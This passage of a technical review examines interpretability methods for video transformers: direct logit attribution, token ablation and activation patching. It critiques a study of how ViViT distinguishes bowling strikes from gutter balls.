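The middle column is for a task in which the probe has to tell ordinary clips from ones where, for example, an object vanishes, and guessing would give 50%. Ablation badly hurt performance on tasks that depend on time but hardly affected recognition of still images. A feature below these layers probably influences judgements about motion largely through attention, which is one of the places where the linear estimate is least reliable. It makes sense to check early-layer motion scores with real ablations before trusting their sizes.

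A follow-up, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), intervenes on VideoMAE's internal representations while the model runs. It uses concept activation vectors, the kind of direction TCAV learns from examples, rather than SAE features.

### Removing the tokens with the largest direct contributions

Direct logit attribution is a close relative of the gradient score. It applies to models that classify from a class token. If $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention step and the per-token network in block $l$ add to that token, and we ignore the final normalisation, the logit for class $c$ is

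$$L_c = w_c \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_l (w_c \cdot a_l + w_c \cdot m_l) + b_c$$

Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution, which excludes its effects through later blocks. If an attention step adds 0.1 to the logit directly and another 0.5 by activating a later block, its direct contribution is 0.1, while the gradient includes an estimate of both effects.

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) applied this method to ViViT, a 12-layer video transformer trained on Kinetics-400. The study compares two bowling clips, one where the ball hits the pins and one where it rolls into the gutter. The model labels both "bowling", and most of the direct contribution to that label comes from layer 9 onwards.

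Chereddy then ranked the individual patch tokens by their contribution to "bowling" and set the top 10%, or 313 tokens, to zero. The table gives the logits for "bowling" and for the runner-up, "throwing ball".

| Clip | Bowling, before and after | Throwing ball, before and after | Lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 17.00 → 16.66 | 9.04 → 9.13 | 7.96 → 7.52 |
| Gutter | 16.52 → 16.50 | 6.38 → 6.63 | 10.14 → 9.87 |

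The "bowling" logit fell by only 0.34 in one clip and 0.02 in the gutter clip. In the gutter clip, its lead over "throwing ball" fell by 0.27, about 17 times as much as the logit itself, so the measured effect can depend heavily on the choice of output. Neither change came close to altering the label.

The ranking may be the problem. As in TimeSformer, the patch tokens have no direct route to the logit after the last block. Multiplying a patch token by the class weights, as direct logit attribution normally would, therefore measures how closely the token resembles the "bowling" direction, not how much of it reaches the logit. A gradient at an earlier layer would follow the actual route, through attention to the class token, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a gradient ranking to fail in the same way. The experiment also has no comparison with 313 random tokens, so we can't tell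 whether the chosen tokens mattered more than others.

Chereddy concludes that the model handles the outcome separately from classifying the action. A simpler explanation is that the lane and the pins appear in many tokens across many frames, so the remaining 90% still contain plenty of evidence of bowling. Bertasius and colleagues found that a model without attention across frames did nearly as well on Kinetics-400, so the classification need not depend much on the ball's path.

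### Patching a strike into a gutter ball

Since both clips have the same label, the logit can't be used to find where the model represents the outcome. Chereddy used the difference between the two clips' activations instead. The length of this difference more than tripled between layer 5 and the final layer. (A linear probe was no help, because it separated the clips perfectly from the first layer. With only two videos, any difference in the background is enough.)

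The next step was activation patching. Chereddy copied the output of one attention step or one per-token network from the strike run into the gutter run and measured the change in the last layer's activation:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\lVert\Delta_{patch}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{strike}\rVert}\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{patch}\cdot\Delta_{strike}) \times 100\%$$

Here $\Delta_{strike}$ is the original difference between the clips and $\Delta_{patch}$ is the change the patch causes. Between layers 4 and 10, the attention steps recovered 38% to 54% and the per-token networks 42% to 60%. The per-token network scored higher than the attention step in every layer except the tenth. This result is the basis for the paper's title, in which attention gathers the evidence and the per-token networks, or MLPs, assemble it into a concept.

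The measure overstates recovery too much to support that conclusion. It compares only the lengths of the two changes, as long as they point even slightly the same way. If the original difference is (10, 0) and a patch causes a change of (1, 5), the recovery is 51%, although the patch has reproduced only a tenth of the difference. The 14 recoveries in the paper add up to 672%, so they can't be shares of one signal. Part of the gap between attention and the MLPs could be due to MLP patches disturbing the last layer more.

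Projecting the change onto the original difference would fix this:

$$\frac{\Delta_{patch}\cdot\Delta_{strike}}{\lVert\Delta_{strike}\rVert^2} \times 100\%$$

In the example, this gives the correct 10%. It would also allow attribution patching, because the projection is linear in the last layer's activation and so has a well-defined gradient. The length of the change has no gradient in the unpatched run, where the change is zero. With an SAE at a middle layer, one backward pass from this projection would estimate how much each sparse feature contributes to the difference between a strike and a gutter ball, even though the predicted label is the same. Chereddy plans to search for the circuit automatically on a larger sample of Kinetics-400 and compare the results with integrated gradients. The larger sample would also show whether the pattern holds beyond this one pair of clips.
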